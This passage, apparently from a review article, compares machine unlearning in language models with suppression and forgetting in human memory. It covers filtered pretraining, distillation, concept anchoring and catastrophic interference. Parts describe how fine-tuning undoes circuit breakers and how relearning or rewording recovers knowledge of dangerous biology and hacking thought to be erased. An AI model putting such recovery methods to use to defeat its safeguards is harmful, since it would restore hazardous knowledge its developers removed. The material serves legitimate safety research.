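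The training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of each unsafe answer and then suppressed one of them. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six training orders.

They prove a related result for a simple linear model. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference in weights between two models trained on the same data in different orders, then after $t$ steps of reversed training the difference is

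$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

where $M$ depends on the data to forget and the size of each step. In a direction where $M$ equals 0.2, a difference of 0.1 grows to 3.8 after 20 steps. Both models cannot then be close to the same retrained model, and a method that ignores the order has no way to correct for this.

The proof does not cover redirection. If both linear models train towards the same substitute answers instead, the plus sign becomes a minus, and the difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.001. The models would come to agree on the redirected prompts, but any difference in directions that these prompts don't involve would remain, so they still couldn't both match one reference exactly. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the data to be kept, and many redirection methods use it.

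Most edits therefore can't be expected to match retraining exactly. Researchers can still build networks that never had the content, or had almost none of it, and see how they behave on the tests that redirected networks tend to fail.

### Networks trained on filtered text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out material related to biological weapons. They used another model to help list terms characteristic of the subject from 24,453 documents about it. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, 8–9% of the total. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

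Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on a standard set of four-choice questions about dangerous biology, so a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

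O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned these models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject. The models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve their answers about dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a network so that its activations on dangerous texts point in a completely different direction from before.

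Another test separated ignorance from blocked access more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could read answers they hadn't known. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the passage contained the answer. A redirected network that can't use information in its prompt therefore has a learned reaction to the topic, which a network that only lacked the knowledge would not have. That reaction alone doesn't prove that the old content survives.

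O'Brien and colleagues also tried something close to a substitute. They had a model rewrite the dangerous texts with false biology and added the results to the last part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false texts still taught the model enough about the subject to guess well. Their filters probably missed some relevant documents, so the filtered models are better described as nearly ignorant of the subject.

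### Copying behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a network trained to behave like one that never had the knowledge is also as slow to learn it. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's probabilities on English and Korean text, until the two models' probabilities hardly differed.

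This is an ideal version of the Harry Potter method, because the labels came from a real network without the knowledge rather than from an estimate. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the reference. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division and was then trained to imitate one that could only add and subtract. Two networks can therefore give almost identical answers even though one would learn a skill faster because of what it had learned before.

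A new network that started from random weights was also trained to copy the reference's output (a method called distillation). It came to behave like the reference, but it then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Both imitators had the same training, so the difference in speed must come from what the bilingual model's weights already held.

Engineers rarely have a perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had been through one of three ordinary unlearning methods, including reversed training and RMU. The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A copy can learn only from its teacher's output, so it should not pick up knowledge that the teacher has but that never appears in that output.

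A full copy requires training a network from scratch. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard. With $\alpha$ at zero the network is unchanged, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 it is completely random. More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest, the method made the network as resistant to relearning as retraining on filtered data did, with 60–80% of the compute.

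The gains were less clear on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 5%. They blame this on too little repair, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

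These experiments are strong evidence that matching a reference network's answers does not guarantee removal. But Korean and multiplication are broad skills, and single facts may behave differently. The invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment were mostly unrecoverable after training on wrong answers, even without distillation.

Lee and colleagues did not distil a network that had been redirected to a chosen substitute. A copy of such a network would presumably learn the substitute, along with any old content the network still produced. For example, a copy of the redirected Llama 2 could learn "Mudblood" if the training text led its teacher to produce that answer.

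### Reserving a direction for a concept

Removal would be easier to check if engineers knew where a network stored the content. In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) gives a small language model a separate store, to which the model adds facts as it reads. Subtracting one of five facts lowered recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, where chance was 3.8%, while recall of the others stayed at 84%. Reading the store directly also recovered the subtracted fact no better than chance. But these facts came from text the model had just read, so the experiment tested the removal of recently stored information rather than knowledge learned in training.

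Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reserve a fixed direction in a network's activations for a concept before training. They call this direction an "anchor", so the word does not mean a substitute concept here. Their network takes in a colour as three numbers for red, green and blue, turns it into four or five activations, and is trained to reproduce the colour from them.

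They assigned the first activation to red. For about 83 of the 96,064 training examples, which they had labelled as red, training also minimised

$$1 - \hat z \cdot \hat v$$

where $\hat z$ is the network's activation and $\hat v$ is the chosen direction, both of length one. This is zero when the two point the same way. The few labels were enough to organise related colours around the anchor as well.

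Fraser and Wielopolski then took red away in two ways. While the network is running, suppression subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the red direction, so anyone can undo it by skipping the subtraction. Deletion permanently sets the weights into and out of the first activation to zero. The table gives the error in the reproduced colour, which was zero before either change.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: deletion | Reserved direction: suppression | Reserved direction: deletion |
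|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The anchor alone was enough for suppression, but deletion also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red. Training had pulled red towards the first activation without stopping other colours from using it. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained another design that first pushed every colour away from that direction, then pulled red towards it. With the direction reserved for red, deletion affected red and left cyan intact.

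The larger error after deletion doesn't mean that the network has lost more of its knowledge of red. The error is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct colour, averaged over the three colour channels. When the correct colour is red, an output of middle grey gives an error of 1/4, and a random colour gives an error of 1/3 on average. Suppression tends to produce grey and deletion something closer to a random colour, and neither output contains much information about red.

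The figures come from the most selective networks that Fraser and Wielopolski found among 60 training runs for each design. Deletion was less reliable than suppression across those runs. Fraser and Wielopolski also did not train a comparison network on data without red. Such a network might reproduce red fairly well from what it had learned about orange and purple, in which case deletion would leave a network worse at reproducing red than one never trained on it.

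Deletion may also leave traces. Activations for red could be unusually small before the network scales them to length one, which would reveal that something is missing. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether an attacker could use this difference to recover the concept, and they did not test relearning.

Colours are also much simpler than most things a language model knows. Red has a precise definition and fits in one direction, while knowledge of a novelist or a virus may be spread over many directions and layers. Hong and colleagues found that damaging a single concept vector in a language model left part of the knowledge intact. Reserving directions during training might reduce this problem, but this isn't possible for a model that is already trained.

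## How far the comparison between people and networks holds

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen compared forgetting in people and networks by giving a small neural network the task that Barnes and Underwood had given people 30 years earlier. The network learned one list of pairs, then a second list that gave the same cues new partners. According to Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference*, after the same amount of practice on the second list, people recalled about half of the first list and the network recalled almost none of it.

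French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, gives more detailed figures for a version with arithmetic. The network learned 17 sums involving 1, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right, and then learned 17 sums involving 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. French attributes this to the network using the same weights for both sets of sums.

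A network that gets every old sum wrong seems to have lost them. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set and then retrained the network on the old set.

| Stage | Old sums correct |
|---|---|
| After learning the old sums | 100% |
| After 1 round of new sums | 54% |
| After 5 rounds of new sums | 17.5% |
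| After 40 rounds of new sums | 12.5% |
| After 3 rounds of retraining | 86.3% |
| After 5 rounds of retraining | 97.5% |

The jump to 86.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the retraining also included sums involving 3, which the network had never seen, and it did about as well on those for the first five rounds. It made clearly fewer errors on the old sums only over 25 rounds. A network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily, so something of the old sums had survived, but perhaps not much. French adds that other networks had forgotten more deeply than this.

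The contrast with people also depends on the size of the network. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, trained networks with between half and 100 times the units they needed to memorise the data. Networks with spare units kept more of the first set of associations while learning a conflicting second set. French also describes experiments in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared if the network had first trained on many similar items. A large language model has many weights and a long pretraining, so fine-tuning would probably destroy less in it than new training did in the 1989 network. However, Hewson's networks differ greatly from a language model, since they learned only ten examples at a time.

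New learning may erase old learning in brains too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after eight seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if the first learning had gone. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them. French cites a possible reason why people forget more gradually, from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). They propose that the hippocampus stores new memories first, which keeps them from overwriting what the rest of the cortex already holds. A standard network has no separate store for new memories.

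### Relearning a part and recovering the rest

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 associations between random strings of ten zeros and ones. Teaching it five new associations, without practice on the old ones, then made its answers to the old ones worse. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, its answers to the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten.

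Each association is spread over many weights. Learning the five new ones pushed those weights away from their old values, and practice on some of the old associations pushes them back, which helps the rest. For a simpler network with random changes to its weights, Hinton and Plaut calculated how much an untrained association improves, compared with a retrained one, at the start of retraining. If $k$ associations are retrained, the ratio is

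$$\frac{0.25\,k}{1 + 0.25\,(k-1)}$$

where 0.25 is the average overlap between the weight changes that two random associations call for. The ratio is 94% for 50 retrained associations and 77% for ten. It shrinks as retraining continues.

Because the strings were random, retraining the network on some associations could not have taught it the others, so the others must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used the same reasoning 37 years later when they retrained language models on some facts and tested them on others.

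Hinton and Plaut predicted that people would show the effect too, but saw two ways it might fail. The brain might use different cells for unrelated memories, and the freshly practised answers might compete with the others. In 2001 Stone, Hunkin and Hornby tested the prediction by having people learn the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard. After forgetting some of the positions, people relearned a portion of them, which improved their memory for the rest. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, report that people recovered less in a control condition, which they compare to learning new associations. They also cite a study that found no such recovery. With word lists, hints often make the remaining words harder to recall. The effect is therefore much less certain in people than in networks.

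Stone and Jupp also proved that the effect depends on how the network forgot. If the weights of a simple network with 100 weights and 100 associations drift in random directions, relearning half of the associations cuts the error on the other half by about 50%. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they then considered weights that all shrink towards zero by the same fraction. Here, relearning half of the associations roughly doubles the error on the other half. Yet nothing has been lost, since multiplying every weight by the right number would restore all 100 associations. A network can therefore fail a relearning test while its weights still hold everything it learned, and the same could be true of a person.

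### Five differences

A person who keeps "Africa" out of mind must do so again every time they see "beach", and they can stop whenever they like. Engineers who fine-tune a network intervene only during training, and the changed weights then produce the substitute without further effort. Findings about the act of control, such as the drop in hippocampal activity during direct suppression, are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuned networks. They may be more relevant when engineers correct a network while it is running, as in *Differential Vector Erasure*, because the old content also returns when that correction stops.

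Research on practising a new answer is more relevant. In *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, practice with "damp" made "north" harder to recall from new reminders. The practice consisted of up to 12 attempts, each followed by the right answer. A step of fine-tuning is similar, since it compares the network's prediction with a label. This similarity gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to affect prompts outside the training set. But the researchers attribute the human effect to inhibition, and ordinary fine-tuning has no separate inhibitory process, so the cause would have to be different.

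People recall about 6% less of what they have suppressed, whereas a redirected network may almost never give the old answer. Because the effects differ so much in size, the fact that people keep most of a suppressed memory doesn't show that networks do too. Nor does a network's failure to give the old answer prove that the knowledge is gone, since the network in the 1989 work on sums retained something of them even when it got few right. Tulving and Pearlstone's conclusion that recall is a poor guide to what is in memory also applies to networks, and seems to matter more for them because their answers can change so completely. Relearning is a useful further test for both. In people, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008), in *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, found that material forgotten through recalling competing material benefited especially from relearning.

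A person's memory changes over time even without further practice. Berens, Richards and Horner (2020), in *Dissociating memory accessibility and precision in forgetting*, tested people's memory for the locations of words over four days. People lost access to some locations but remembered the others as precisely as before. Some traces may last a lifetime. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* describes someone who relearned a list of words after 67 years and averaged 2.9 correct words for the part in its original order, against 1.6 for the part in scrambled order. This result comes from one person and, according to the paper, may not be reliable.

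A finished network doesn't change by itself over time, so spontaneous recovery in people gives no reason to expect a redirected model to regain its old content while it sits on a server. Hinton and Plaut described a network that could change in this way. Each connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that faded by itself. Practising a few old associations set the fast weights so that they cancelled the effect of newer learning, and the old associations came back until the fast weights faded. As with people, testing an ordinary network right after training may give a different result from testing it later, if somebody trains it further in between.

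How well the comparison holds also depends on the substitute. In the human case, the substitute "snorkel" is a particular word that a participant has recently studied, and it may fade before the original word, "Africa", does. Redirecting Stephen King to Donald Trump is fairly similar, so human research on interference suggests training the network to stop answering "Trump", without showing it anything about King, and checking whether the old content about King returns. The comparison fits the Harry Potter method less well, and noise least well, because neither gives the old content a single substitute that could later fade. The Harry Potter method instead teaches a different bland continuation at almost every word.

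In people, a substitute is expected to work less well if it resembles the old memory. The same may also be true in networks, because this requires only that brains and networks both store similar things in overlapping places.

The last difference is that experimenters have less access to a brain than to a network. They can't run each test on a fresh copy of a brain, or compare it with an otherwise identical brain that never learned the word. If a new cue brings the knowledge back, that is equally good evidence in people and networks that it was still there. If the cue fails, more doubt remains about a person, because the experimenter has fewer other things to try. Researchers can therefore get good ideas for network tests from human experiments, but the human results are a poor substitute for running those tests on networks.

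### Human terms in recent papers

Some recent papers on unlearning borrow terms as well as a test from research on human memory. Polowczyk and colleagues used the labels "short-term" and "long-term" forgetting, which led them to interpret slow recovery as a sign that training had replaced a concept. The results for UCE contradict that interpretation.

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) borrow a procedure from brain scanning. Neuroscientists compare activity during a task with activity at rest to find the regions involved in the task. Li and colleagues compare an image generator's activity for a prompt that describes a concept with its activity for an empty prompt, and select the parts that respond most to the concept. They then train those parts to respond to the concept as the original network responded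 to the empty prompt. Across five kinds of attack, the erased concepts came back less often than with the other methods tested. The result is useful for engineering, but it does not test any claim about human memory. Brain scans of this kind find where activity changes, which may not be where the memory trace is.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) starts from a theory of memory that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1983. In that theory, activating one memory partly activates others linked to it, so well-connected facts are easier to recall. Shah and colleagues reasoned that if unlearning only suppresses a network's answers, the network should still produce well-connected facts more often than others. If unlearning damages the links, this advantage should disappear.

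They drew a map of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events in the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear in the same chapters, and a similar map for US senators from Wikipedia articles. They then scored each question by the names in it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question mentions the name $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is how many links separate $n$ from the nearest central figure. A question scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 if it mentions Harry and someone one link away once each. The table shows how this score correlated with correct answers in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights.

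| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After the Harry Potter method | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After reversed training with a preservation term | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The theory correctly predicted the first row, and the second matches what Shah and colleagues expected if redirection leaves the links in place. But redirection sometimes had little effect. The largest model's accuracy on the questions about senators fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%, and a correlation should remain after such a small change.

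The negative correlation goes beyond the prediction, which was only that the advantage would disappear. Shah and colleagues explain it with McCloskey and Cohen's idea of shared weights. A well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so reversed training damages those weights repeatedly. They conclude that reversed training comes closer to real erasure than redirection does.

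Their follow-up experiment gives a reason to doubt this. They rewrote questions to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact. After redirection, adding names raised correct answers from 11% to 69%. This looks like blocked access that better cues overcame, unless the added names gave some answers away. After reversed training, lowering the score of highly connected questions raised correct answers from 37% to 62%. Rewording a question can't put a fact back into the weights, so many of those facts had survived. The network may instead have learned to fail when a question contains many forbidden names, which is how Ren and colleagues describe reversed training. The starting figures are also puzzling, because before the rewriting, the highly connected questions got more correct answers after reversed training than the poorly connected ones (37% against 13%), while the reported correlation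 is in the opposite direction.

The score counts names in the question, so it measures how many reminders the network gets as well as how connected the fact is. The positive correlations may therefore have less to do with spreading activation than with the simpler principle that reminders help recall, as when the word "weapons" helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students remember "bomb".
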